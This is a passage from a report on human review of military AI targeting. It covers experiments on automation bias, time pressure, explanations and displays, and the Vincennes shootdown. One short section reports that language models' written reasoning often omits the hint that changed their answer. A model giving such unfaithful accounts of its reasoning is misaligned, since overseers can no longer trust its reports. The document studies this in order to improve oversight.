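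Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested 135 students and later 423 American adults online on a task that was difficult but doable. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial photographs, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians, in about five seconds. One photograph then came back without its symbol, and participants had to remember which it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could revise it before choosing whether to fire a missile. These decisions had no deadline. The researchers had shown participants pictures of children and of the destruction left by a drone strike, and most said they took the task seriously.

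When the robot disagreed, the students reversed their answer 58.3% of the time and the online participants 67.3%. The students' accuracy fell from 72.1% before the robot spoke to 53.8% after it disagreed, and the online participants' accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. The robot disagreed in only half of the trials, so over all the trials accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points for the students and about 12 for the online participants.

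The main weakness is that participants couldn't check the robot's answers. The symbol had disappeared, so they could only decide whether to trust their own memory or the robot, and the online group rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Participants also never learned whether an answer had been right, so they had little chance of discovering that the robot's advice was useless. An operator who can zoom in on a truck is better placed to catch an error. But many real recommendations are closer to the experiment. If the software gives a name and a score based on thousands of phone records, the person approving it may have no practical way to repeat the analysis.

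More reassuringly, people who had first identified civilians were less likely to change their minds than people who had first identified enemies, so the robot was less likely to persuade people to attack than to dissuade them. This protection depends on the person having formed a view first, and an operator who first sees the truck already labelled has not done so.

People also say they distrust machines on moral questions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of robot and human advisers in military ethical decisions, participants often doubted that a computer program could understand right and wrong, and none of those the robot advised described following it blindly. But people's written reasons may not match what they do. They may also be wary of a computer's judgment on whether a strike is justified but much less wary of its identification of a vehicle as an army truck, even though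 that identification may determine whether they strike.

### What hurry does to checking

The clearest evidence on time pressure comes from *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023). Participants played a game in which they chose a medicine for each sick alien based on its symptoms and a set of rules. The screen showed everything they needed to find the best answer. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time.

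In the main experiment, 316 online participants worked for 20 minutes. Half saw a timer that allowed 60 seconds for each alien and turned red when the time ran out, though they could carry on after that. Some received the AI's advice along with the question, and others had to give their own answer first. Swaroop and colleagues counted how often people gave the same answer as the AI when its advice was wrong or second-best.

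| | Same answer as bad advice, no timer | Same answer as bad advice, with timer | Time per question, with timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice shown with the question | 41% | 59% | 41 seconds |
| Advice shown after a first answer | 36% | 44% | 55 seconds |

Among people who saw the advice straight away, the timer raised the share of bad advice that their answers matched from 41% to 59%. In 100 puzzles, 40 of them with bad advice, they would have matched about 24 bad answers instead of 16. Some matches were probably coincidences, because people working alone also choose wrong and second-best medicines. The rise still suggests that people checked less when hurried, since the AI's advice was no worse with the timer.

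An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, with 159 people, found no significant increase. Everyone alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. People who had started without a timer kept working quickly after their first timed block, even though the timer was gone. If operators behave the same way, someone who moves from missile defence to reviewing planned strikes could keep rushing even when they have hours to decide.

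Participants also differed widely in how much they relied on bad advice. Those who relied on it more in the first ten minutes also tended to do so in the next ten, with or without the timer. The less reliant half scored better than both the AI alone and people without AI. When hurried, the more reliant half did no better than the AI alone, so having them review its advice added no measurable accuracy.

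### Why rare errors are harder to catch

If software recommends 1,000 targets and is right 95% of the time, it makes 50 errors. A reviewer who catches 40% of them will find 20 and approve the other 30.

The number of wrong approvals is the number of cases × the software's error rate × the share of errors the reviewer misses, which here is 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.60 = 30. Software that was right 97% of the time would also produce 30 wrong attacks per 1,000 cases with no reviewer. Adding this reviewer therefore reduces wrong attacks about as much as raising the software's accuracy by two percentage points, from 95% to 97%.

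The reviewer will also reject some correct recommendations. If they reject 2% of the 950 correct ones, they will make 19 mistaken objections, compared with 20 justified ones. A commander who looks into the objections will find that nearly half were mistaken, and may start pressing the reviewer to approve more.

It is partly reasonable for a reviewer who is unsure to accept a very accurate machine's output. Suppose the picture looks slightly off in 80% of the cases where the software is wrong and 10% of those where it is right. If the software is right 70% of the time, a picture that looks off means an error about 77% of the time. If the software is right 95% of the time, such a picture means an error only about 30% of the time. Most of the reviewer's suspicions are then false alarms, even though the reviewer is just as good at noticing problems.

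The rarity of errors makes this worse, because it is hard to keep searching for something that usually isn't there. Someone who reviews 50 recommendations a day will encounter two or three errors on an average day if the software is right 95% of the time. If it is right 99% of the time, about six days in ten will pass with no errors. Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, reviewed earlier experiments and found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with software that was consistently very accurate than with software whose accuracy varied.

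More accurate software is still better, even if it makes reviewers careless. If it is right 99% of the time and the reviewer now catches only 10% of its errors, nine wrong approvals get through per 1,000 cases instead of 30. But the reviewer catches only one error per 1,000 cases, so nearly all the protection comes from the software. If the army responds to the better software by processing five times as many targets, there will be 45 wrong approvals, compared with 30 before the improvement.

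Unfortunately, the experiments that put figures on people's reliance on bad advice used machines that were wrong far more often than this:

| Experiment | How often the advice was bad | Could people check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | About half the time | In the easier rounds; not always in the harder ones |
| Holbrook and colleagues | About half the time | No |
| Swaroop and colleagues | 40%, half of which was only second-best | Yes |

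Measuring how often people catch rare errors takes many reviews. To measure a catch rate of about 40% to within ten percentage points either way, a researcher needs roughly 90 errors. If the software is wrong 5% of the time, that means more than 1,800 reviews, and comparing two procedures takes even more. A researcher could easily collect those reviews by giving 150 people 12 cases each, but 12 cases are too few for anyone to learn to rely on the software, and the relevant reviewers are those who have already approved several thousand good recommendations.

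Applying the 58% or 59% from these studies to an army's targeting staff would therefore be a mistake. Real operators can often check more than Holbrook's students could, which should help. But they may also have much better reasons to trust their software, which would make its rare errors harder to notice.

### Missing what the machine did not flag

The family in the truck involves an error of omission. None of the experiments in that table tested this kind of error, because each one showed the participant a case and asked about it.

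*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the classic experiment, in which students performed a simulated flight task. Some had an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect, and others had no aid. When the aid failed to point out an event, students with it missed the event more often than those without it. They also followed some of the aid's wrong instructions even though other instruments, which they knew to be accurate, contradicted it.

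People took a long time to notice problems in Cummings and Mitchell's four-drone experiment. This also suggests that people who judge cases well when asked may do much worse when they have to notice for themselves that a case needs judging.

An aid that warns about civilians can be valuable and still cause this error. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that civilians are present at 100 of 1,000 targets, and that an operator working alone would spot them at 80 and miss 20. Software spots them at 90. If the operator kept searching as carefully as before, they would find civilians at eight of the remaining ten targets and miss two. If they started treating "no warning" as "no civilians" and found them at only two of the ten, they would miss eight. That is far fewer than the 20 they would miss alone, but four times as many as they would miss if they used the software and kept searching carefully.

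The software's misses also won't be spread evenly. If it can't detect people under a canvas roof, every family under one depends on the operator, even though the software succeeds 90% of the time elsewhere.

Attitudes to blame may also discourage operators from vetoing attacks. According to research cited by Kahn and colleagues, people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are the same. If a weapon attacks unless vetoed, its operator may therefore find it easier to live with missing the family than with wrongly stopping a strike on a rocket launcher.

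### What helped, and by how much

In the alien experiment, making people answer before they saw the advice reduced their agreement with bad advice under time pressure from 59% to 44%, but added 14 seconds to each decision. That delay is negligible for an air strike that takes hours to plan, but it would use up almost all of the 15-second window in the earlier truck example. Without the timer, the difference between the two procedures was not statistically significant.

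Answering first can't be enough on its own, because many participants in the aircraft and robot experiments did so and still deferred to the machine. It probably works best when people can recheck the evidence to find out who is right, as they could in the alien game. Holbrook's participants had nothing left to inspect when the robot disagreed with their answers.

Swaroop and colleagues also looked at whether some people need the delay more than others. On hard questions under time pressure, participants who relied more on the advice scored 55% when they saw it first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. Less reliant participants scored about the same either way but took longer when they had to answer first. The researchers present this as exploratory, but it suggests that armies could use training to identify operators who copy bad advice, then slow those operators down or give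 them another job.

Skill at the task seems to help too. Among Horowitz and Kahn's 9,000 participants, those who got every practice round right later changed 18% of their answers after AI advice, while those who got none right changed over 25%. But people who are good at recognising aircraft have more reason to stick to their answers, so this comparison doesn't show that they were better at spotting wrong advice.

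Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. The study did not assign participants their level of AI knowledge, so other differences between them might explain the pattern. Still, an army whose only training on automation bias is a one-hour slideshow should worry that a little knowledge could make its soldiers more likely to follow AI advice.

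The best recent evidence on military education comes from Kahn and colleagues, who repeated the aircraft experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier study who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. The cadets changed their answers only a little more than half as often as the comparison group. The paper's summary statistics give the rates as 14% for cadets and 23% for the comparison group, while its main comparison gives them as 6.5% and 11.6%.

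The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training (8.5%) as when told that it was still in testing (4.6%). The description made almost no difference to the young public. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and outside the laboratory it makes sense to trust a system more if it has passed more tests. But the researchers randomly set whether the advice in the experiment was right or wrong, so an adviser described as extensively tested was no more accurate than one described as still in testing.

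The whole difference between the groups is hard to attribute to training. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the public, so they may have kept their answers because those answers were better. More of the cadets had also studied science or engineering, West Point had selected them, and they took the test three years after the public did, when tools like ChatGPT had become familiar. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they can't prove that training was the cause. To find out, an army could randomly assign half of a class to a course on automation bias and then test everyone on the same images.

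*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares Airbus and Boeing aircraft. It concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

Another experiment by Skitka and her co-authors, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), gives some support for holding operators accountable. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias than students who did not. It therefore matters what operators are accountable for. If superiors question every rejected target but never ask about approved ones, accountability could make operators approve more. An operator who gets credit for the number of targets processed also has a reason to check each one less carefully.

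### Would people do better without the machine?

The strongest objection to all this evidence is that people also make mistakes without the software. Judging how dangerous it is for an operator to miss 60% of the software's errors requires knowing how many errors the same operator would make alone. If a person working alone attacks the wrong target in 80 cases out of 1,000, and a mediocre reviewer using the software wrongly approves 30, the software is a large improvement.

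The alien experiment supports this objection. Its scores gave full marks for the best medicine and half marks for the second-best:

| | No timer | With timer |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 66% | 51% |
| AI alone | About 70% | About 70% |
| Person who saw the advice with the question | 77% | 74% |
| Person who answered first, then saw the advice | 79% | 76% |

When the AI's advice was bad, hurried people who saw it straight away gave the same answer 59% of the time, but overall they scored 23 points higher than hurried people with no AI. The AI helped more when people were in a hurry because their unaided performance fell so much. Hurried people who saw the advice straight away also did slightly better than the AI alone, so their checking helped. Judging the AI only by how often people copied its bad advice would have made it look harmful.

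The robot experiment had the opposite result. Students who were right 72% of the time on their own became less accurate when they took advice from a machine that was right about half the time. So reviewed software can do better or worse than an unaided person, depending on how good each is at the task and whether the person can tell when to overrule the software. Software that recognises vehicles better than people do may still be worse than them at telling whether a bus is carrying soldiers, and a single accuracy score would not show this.

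To settle the question for a particular weapon or targeting tool, an army would need to test the same cases under four conditions: operators alone, the software alone, operators who see the software's recommendation from the start, and operators who decide before seeing it. The researchers would have to know who was in each truck, which they could arrange by staging the scenes. Some cases should include a decisive fact that isn't in the software's data, such as a phone call from the bus company, because a person ought to be most useful in those cases. The participants should be working operators who are already used to the software, and they should face realistic time limits.

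Researchers should report civilians wrongly attacked separately from military targets missed. Neither figure means much alone, because an operator could avoid hitting any civilians by rejecting every recommendation, or avoid missing any targets by approving every one. They should also report the expected number of civilians harmed over a whole campaign, because software that halves the error rate but triples the number of attacks increases that number by half.

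The operators working alone should not have used the software before. In the 2023 paper *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI on a classification task kept making its errors after the researchers took it away, and extended them to ambiguous cases. If an army tested operators without the software after they had used it for a year, they might do no better than they did with it, partly because they had learned its mistakes.

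## Experiments on explanations and displays

Operators might reject more bad recommendations if the software explained them. Article 36 asked for such explanations in 2013, and diplomats in Geneva were still arguing about the word "explainable" in 2026. Researchers have run dozens of experiments on whether explanations improve people's decisions. Most participants were students or online workers, but several experiments used military tasks, and a recent one tested army aviators.

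### What an operator has to understand

Imagine that software labels a pickup truck half hidden behind a barn as a rocket carrier, because of the long tubes on its bed, and recommends a strike. The tubes are actually irrigation pipes, the truck belongs to a farmer, and his two children are asleep in the cab.

The operator could understand three different things about the software:

- how it behaves in general, for instance that it often mistakes pipes for rockets and can't see into a cab
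- why it produced this output, which is that it detected tubes
- how uncertain this output is, which may be more than usual because the barn hides half the truck

Operators can learn how the software generally behaves during training, weeks before they have to review a recommendation. That knowledge also affects how they interpret the reasons the software gives. An operator who knows that it confuses pipes with rockets will see "tubes detected" as a cue to zoom in, while one who doesn't may see it as confirmation that rockets are present.

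Designers commonly show an AI's reasons and uncertainty in several ways. One method hides random parts of an image many times, records how far the score for the label "rocket carrier" falls each time, and highlights the parts that affect the score most. Other software retrieves similar past cases from its data, displays a confidence score, or has a language model write out reasons.

| Technique | What the operator would see | What it would leave out |
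|---|---|---|
| Highlighted image regions | The tubes glowing red | Whether they are rockets or pipes |
| Similar past cases | Photographs of three trucks that did carry rockets | Trucks carrying pipes, if the data contained none |
| Confidence score | "Rocket carrier, 91%" | How often the software is right about half-hidden trucks |
| Written reasons | "Long tubes on bed. Launch site 2 km away." | That the enemy abandoned the launch site months ago |

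None of these would reveal the children unless a sensor had detected them, so an operator could understand the software perfectly and still not know the children were there.

*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), by the military sensor maker Hensoldt and the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, gives an example more favourable to highlighting. In its scenario, a submarine's software can't classify an approaching boat as civilian or military. It scores "training ship" at 28% and "patrol boat" at 20%. The highlighting shows that an object on the bow raised the military score. The officer zooms in, recognises a whaling harpoon, and dives the submarine to avoid a collision.

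The highlighting showed the officer where to look, but an officer who didn't know what a harpoon looks like might have mistaken it for a gun. The boat was a whaler, a type the software had probably never seen. Both of the software's labels were wrong, and the scores were useful only because they were low. The scenario is imaginary, so it illustrates how highlighting could help but isn't evidence that officers would use it this well.

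### Do explanations help people catch errors?

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out a problem with earlier studies that seemed to show that explanations improve people's decisions. The AI in those studies was much better at the task than the people were, so anything that made people follow it would raise their scores. In one study, people identified fake reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the AI's help, but the AI on its own reached 87%.

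Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers and compared groups of about 100. Participants judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive, or answered 20 law school admission questions. After each answer, they learned whether it was right. In the review tasks, the AI was right 84% of the time. Participants earned an extra bonus for scoring above 90%, which they couldn't do by copying the AI.

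Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence score. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for the law questions. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the recommendation and confidence score, and 88% when the AI also explained its preferred answer. Adding explanations did not significantly improve scores in any of the three tasks, even when a person had written them.

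These averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes there were easy to spot, so participants may have learned to rely on it less.

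They also tested a version in which the AI gave reasons for its top two choices when its confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve, perhaps because a person can doubt an answer without knowing the right one.

For weapons, it matters which errors an explanation reduces, because a display could raise a reviewer's overall accuracy and still cause more wrongful attacks. In an invented example, a reviewer sees 1,000 recommendations, 950 of them correct. Without explanations, the reviewer rejects 57 of the correct ones and approves 30 of the 50 bad ones, which makes 87 mistakes. Explanations make the reviewer more likely to agree, so they reject only 19 correct recommendations but approve 35 bad ones, which makes 54 mistakes. Accuracy rises from 91% to 95%, but the reviewer approves five more wrongful attacks.

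The type of explanation may also matter. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes a stock-trading experiment in which the AI was sometimes confidently wrong. People followed its wrong advice more often when it showed them similar examples than when it showed them important features or rules. Similarly, if an AI identified a farmer's truck as a rocket carrier, photographs of three real rocket carriers could mislead the operator into agreeing.

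### Making people think, and making checks easy

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) compared ordinary explanations with cognitive forcing, which is screen design that makes people think before they accept advice. People either had to give their own answer first, wait for the advice, or ask to see it. These designs reduced over-reliance significantly more than explanations did. Swaroop and colleagues found a similar effect in their alien experiment, where people under time pressure copied bad advice less often if they had to answer first.

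Participants tended to prefer the designs that helped them less, so an army that chose its interface based on operators' preferences might choose a worse one. The forcing designs also mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, and may be least useful to the operators who need the most help.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2022) reports that explanations can also work without forcing. It argues that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against the effort of doing the task themselves and the benefit of getting it right. In the experiments, people solved mazes with an AI's help. An explanation saves little work on an easy maze, because people can find the exit just as quickly themselves. On a hard maze, a line tracing the AI's route can save a lot of work, because seeing whether the line crosses a wall is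 easier than solving the maze. Explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI in the hard mazes.

This theory explains many of the disappointing results. A highlighted word in a beer review shows what influenced the AI, but the reader still has to judge the whole review. In the truck example, the operator could easily check an explanation that was a sharp close-up of the tubes. If the explanation were that the driver's phone resembled 4,000 other phones, the operator would have almost no way to check it, however clearly the screen presented it.

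Other studies are similarly mixed. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a 2025 review, covers 13 studies of how explanations affected performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found a decline. In *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, Haag (2025) pooled classification experiments and found that AI support improved people's performance, but that the explanations weren't the main reason. The type of explanation made little difference overall, which fits poorly with the stock-trading result.

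Explanations have helped in some large experiments. Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, had 4,302 online participants classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and explanations improved their performance. On the evidence so far, though, a typical explanation changes average accuracy only a little and often makes people agree more with the software. The main exceptions seem to be explanations that make an error easy to see.

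*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) pooled 370 results, measuring differences in standard deviations so that different tasks could be compared. People with AI did 0.63 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The combination did 0.54 worse than AI alone where the AI was better, and 0.46 better than people alone where people were better. A reviewer may therefore add little by second-guessing the make of a vehicle, if software recognises vehicles better, and much more by judging whether the people around it are farm workers.

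### Tests with unmanned vehicles

The best-known model of what a military system should reveal about itself comes from Chen and her colleagues, who published it in 2014. It has three levels, which *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) sets out along with several tests of the model:

1. The system's current state, goals and plans, such as "approaching the truck, 40 seconds to impact".
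2. Its reasoning and the constraints it took into account, such as "selected for the tubes on its bed".
3. What it predicts will happen and how uncertain it is, such as "85% chance of destroying the truck; cannot detect passengers".

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested these levels with students who directed unmanned vehicles. For each mission, software recommended a main plan and a backup. Participants completed eight missions with basic information about the plans, eight with reasons added, and eight with predictions and uncertainty also added. In each set, the main plan was wrong three times because of information from outside the software, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report.

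Participants performed best with all three levels. They got better at both accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones, as supporters of explanations hope. The set-up resembles the case of the requisitioned bus, in which the decisive fact might be a phone call that never reached the munition. If the screen lists what the software considered, an operator who knows about the call can see that it's missing. But Mercado's software was wrong 37.5% of the time, so participants had good reason to keep checking, and operators of very accurate software would have much less reason to.

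Adding relevant detail to an explanation doesn't always help. In an experiment that the 2018 review describes, participants guided a convoy while software suggested changes of route. When the software gave a reason, such as "dense fog ahead", people were less complacent about its suggestions and chose better routes. When it also reported how old the information was, as in "dense fog ahead, 1 hour", the benefit disappeared. The researchers thought people found the time hard to interpret. Operators still need to know how old their information is. A label such as "last seen 1 hour ago" might work better, but the experiment didn't test one.

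The most discouraging results come from a series of Australian experiments, which *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) extended and summarised. The researchers designed the displays in consultation with Australia's defence science agency. For each mission, students chose between two unmanned vehicles by comparing travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery. Software recommended one of the two and was right 80% of the time.

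The more detailed display included graphs of how the software had calculated each vehicle's scores. If the software had overlooked a factor, such as rain along a route, its symbol appeared on the map but not on the graph. The explanation was therefore accurate, and anyone who compared the graph with the map could see the error.

Across six experiments, the detailed display made people better at accepting good advice but not at rejecting bad advice. It also made them more inclined to agree with the software in general. In the two newest experiments, with 73 and 88 students, people could also choose when to see the extra detail. They asked for it on about two missions in five, and having the choice didn't make their decisions more accurate. In the first of these two experiments, they didn't ask for it more often on missions where a mistake would cost them more money.

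The students were novices, and a mistake could cost them at most part of a bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars. Trained operators deciding whether to kill someone might compare the map with the graph more carefully. Still, these experiments show that a display can contain everything a person needs to catch an error without making them more likely to catch it.

Showing confidence scores didn't help in this kind of task either. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that telling people whether the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident did not make their decisions more accurate. The study by Bansal and colleagues can't show whether confidence scores help, because everyone in it who received advice also saw a score.

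Another option is to show operators the information without a recommendation, so that they have nothing to defer to. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found signs that people examined the extra information more closely when they had no recommendation. But they decided faster and more accurately with one, and the extra information improved their decisions only when it came with a recommendation.

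### The time it takes to read

Reading an explanation can use up the time an operator needs to act on it. At an ordinary reading speed of four words a second, a 40-word explanation takes ten seconds to read. That is half of a 20-second approval, and it would leave five seconds of the 15-second window in the earlier truck example.

Three extra seconds per review would cut the share of aborts that arrive within that window from about 76% to half. But a display could also save time by helping the operator understand the scene faster. If it saved three seconds per review, about 90% of aborts would arrive in time.

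Experiments have found both effects:

| Experiment | Task | Effect of the more detailed display on time |
|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | Choosing plans for unmanned vehicles | No increase |
| Stowers and colleagues, a replication with a changed screen | Almost the same | Slower responses |
| Helldin and colleagues | Classifying targets with an automated classifier | Slower decisions and more work |
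| Tatasciore and colleagues, pooled results | Choosing between two unmanned vehicles | Faster correct decisions |

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes the replication and Helldin's experiment. In both, people took longer but performed better when they had more information. Helldin's experiment is the closest of the four to checking a weapon's target, because participants had to decide what the targets were. They classified more targets correctly when they saw how accurate the sensors were and how uncertain the software was.

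The difference may depend on whether the display does part of the operator's work. The Australian graphs probably saved time because they added up scores that participants would otherwise have had to work out from the map. Judging whether the people beside a truck are farm workers involves no such calculation, so more information is more likely to give the operator more to read.

The Australian researchers Tatasciore and Loft also tested time pressure in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, giving participants either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject advice. People with 12 seconds made less accurate decisions. The detailed display helped people overall, but it didn't reduce the harm from time pressure. An army that halves its operators' review time therefore can't count on better explanations to make up for it.

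Extra information can burden even experienced people. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested 24 US Army aviators on a simulator that gave them several tasks at once. Software took over some of the work when it classified an aviator as overloaded. The aviators' workload rose when the display showed what the automation was doing and why. Without this information, they understood the situation better and were better at predicting what would happen next.

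Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding the reasons by default and showing them on request or only in certain phases of a flight. This might suit a busy pilot, but the aviators weren't reviewing targets. Hiding the reasons on a targeting screen would be risky, because the Australian students often didn't ask for the details, and an operator who sees nothing wrong has little reason to ask.

### When the explanation isn't the real reason

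An explanation may not reflect what drove the output, even if people read it carefully. The method that hides parts of a picture estimates what mattered in the original from how the software responds to the altered images. It can convincingly highlight the tubes while missing a less obvious influence, such as the angle of the photograph.

Written reasons from language models have a similar problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic put hints about the answers into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's only 39%. Newer models may do better or worse, but the experiment shows that fluent written reasoning can omit the factor that changed the answer.

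In the example of the farmer's truck, a language model might have chosen the label because an analyst had named the image file "launcher", but then explained its choice with two sentences about the tubes. The operator could spend the whole review checking the tubes without learning about the file name.

The sentences would still be useful. An operator can check the claim "Launch site 2 km away", and if the enemy has abandoned the site, the operator has a reason to stop the strike, whether or not the claim produced the label. The claim's role in producing the label matters more to engineers who want to know where the software will fail next, and to investigators who want to know why it marked the truck.

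### Is reliable performance enough?

These results suggest that armies might do better to ask for reliable performance and well-understood limits than for explanations. People already use many instruments this way. For example, a soldier who guides a bomb with a laser doesn't need an explanation of each reading. Testers can also measure an error rate, while a persuasive explanation may make errors harder to catch. If an army can afford either to halve the software's errors or to add explanations of the software's outputs, halving the errors will probably protect more civilians.

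The main reply is that reliability figures describe average performance, while Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that the particular truck behind the barn is a military objective. Suppose the software was right about 990 of 1,000 test vehicles, making one error among the 950 in the open and nine among the 50 that were partly hidden. An operator who knew only its overall accuracy of 99% would be far too confident about the truck, because the software was wrong about 18% of the vehicles that were partly hidden, as the truck is.

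But this example also shows that known limits can apply to a particular target. The operator learns more about this truck from "Wrong about 18% of partly hidden vehicles" than from a glow around the tubes, and can read it in about two seconds. The army can provide this error rate only if it has tested the software on enough partly hidden vehicles and the software can detect that this truck is partly hidden.

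Even a precise error rate for this kind of vehicle wouldn't fully meet the legal objection. If 82% of such trucks really are rocket carriers, the operator still has to do what is feasible to find out whether this one is. Neither error rates nor reasons can replace looking into the cab, but reasons can help when they point to something the operator can check, such as the tubes or the launch site, or show that the software didn't consider something the operator knows.

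## What the record of real use shows

Operators in real wars work under conditions that experiments can't fully reproduce, such as gunfire, exhaustion and the fear that hesitating will get them killed. The evidence about these operators is uneven, because official investigators have published detailed accounts of a few old disasters, while most of what the public knows about current wars comes from journalists, anonymous officers and military spokespeople.

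### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all roughly 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system combined a long-range radar with computers that could track many aircraft at once. The crew decided what the aircraft was, and Captain William Rogers turned a key to fire, so the weapon needed human approval and did not choose this target itself.

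The ship's computers recorded the radar's measurements and the button presses of most console operators. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, could therefore compare the crew's memories with the data.

| Minutes after detection | What the computers recorded | What the crew believed and did |
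|---|---|---|
| 0 | An aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas, 47 nautical miles away | An operator marked it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 3 | Climbing past 6,000 feet, transmitting an ordinary civilian code | One operator reported a military code, and another labelled the aircraft an F-14 fighter |
| 4 | Climbing past 7,000 feet | An officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised his hand to acknowledge this |
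| 5 | At about 10,000 feet, 20 miles away | The captain had planned to fire at this distance, but held off |
| 6 | Climbing past 11,000 feet | Operators reported that the aircraft was descending |
| 7 | Just under 13,000 feet, 10 miles away | The captain fired two missiles |

The F-14 label came from a device that sent radio queries to a chosen spot and displayed the codes that came back. Operators had to move its aim by hand to follow an aircraft. One operator selected the airliner as it took off, then left the device aimed at the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Investigators thought the military code had probably come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, a civilian and military airport. The main computer never attached that code to the airliner.

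The altitude mistake is stranger, because the petty officer who kept calling out that the aircraft was descending had a read-out at his console that would have shown it climbing. The large screens in front of the captain showed an aircraft's position, course and speed, but its real-time altitude appeared only on the small read-out at each console. The captain's adviser on air threats passed the warning on without checking his own read-out, because he trusted the men who had reported it. The captain was concentrating on a gun battle with Iranian speedboats and didn't normally use his.

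Investigators never fully explained the false report. Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced that a fighter is attacking unconsciously distorts new data to fit that belief. Fogarty also thought the petty officer might have confused altitude with range, which was falling as the airliner approached. In *The Fog of War*, the Navy historian Cox (2018) says the computers had given the airliner a new track number and its old number to an American jet descending far away, so when the captain asked about the old number, he got accurate information about the jet instead. Fogarty's report says no such mix-up occurred.

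Whichever explanation is right, the altitude error was nearly the opposite of automation bias, because the crew believed each other over a computer that was correct. This complicates the view that humans are the safeguard against a machine's mistakes, since Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's information.

Aegis might not have done better alone, because it couldn't identify types of aircraft and had no data that ruled out an F-14. Two senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about the importance of the report that the aircraft was descending rapidly. General George Crist thought it might have been pivotal, while Admiral William Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, since a climbing aircraft could still attack.

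The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The first report of a descent came 20 to 30 seconds before the decision. That was enough time to check a read-out, but someone had to think to do so while the ship was turning so hard that books and equipment fell off the desks.

The captain also had the authority to wait, and had already used it against his adviser's request when the aircraft was 20 miles away. The people who best understood what the aircraft was, including the officer who suggested it might be commercial, did not have that authority. On a nearby frigate, USS Sides, some of the crew identified it as a pilgrimage flight. According to Cox, the frigate's captain also judged it to be an airliner but didn't radio this because he assumed the more advanced ship had better information.

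The US military investigated itself and recommended no disciplinary action. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* contrasted the investigation's findings with Crowe's first public account that the airliner was diving and outside its normal air corridor. The public version of the findings left out that Vincennes had entered Iranian waters while pursuing the speedboats. Some naval officers thought Rogers had got into the situation by being too aggressive. If they were right, he had already lost much of his time to review the aircraft by the time it took off.

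### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

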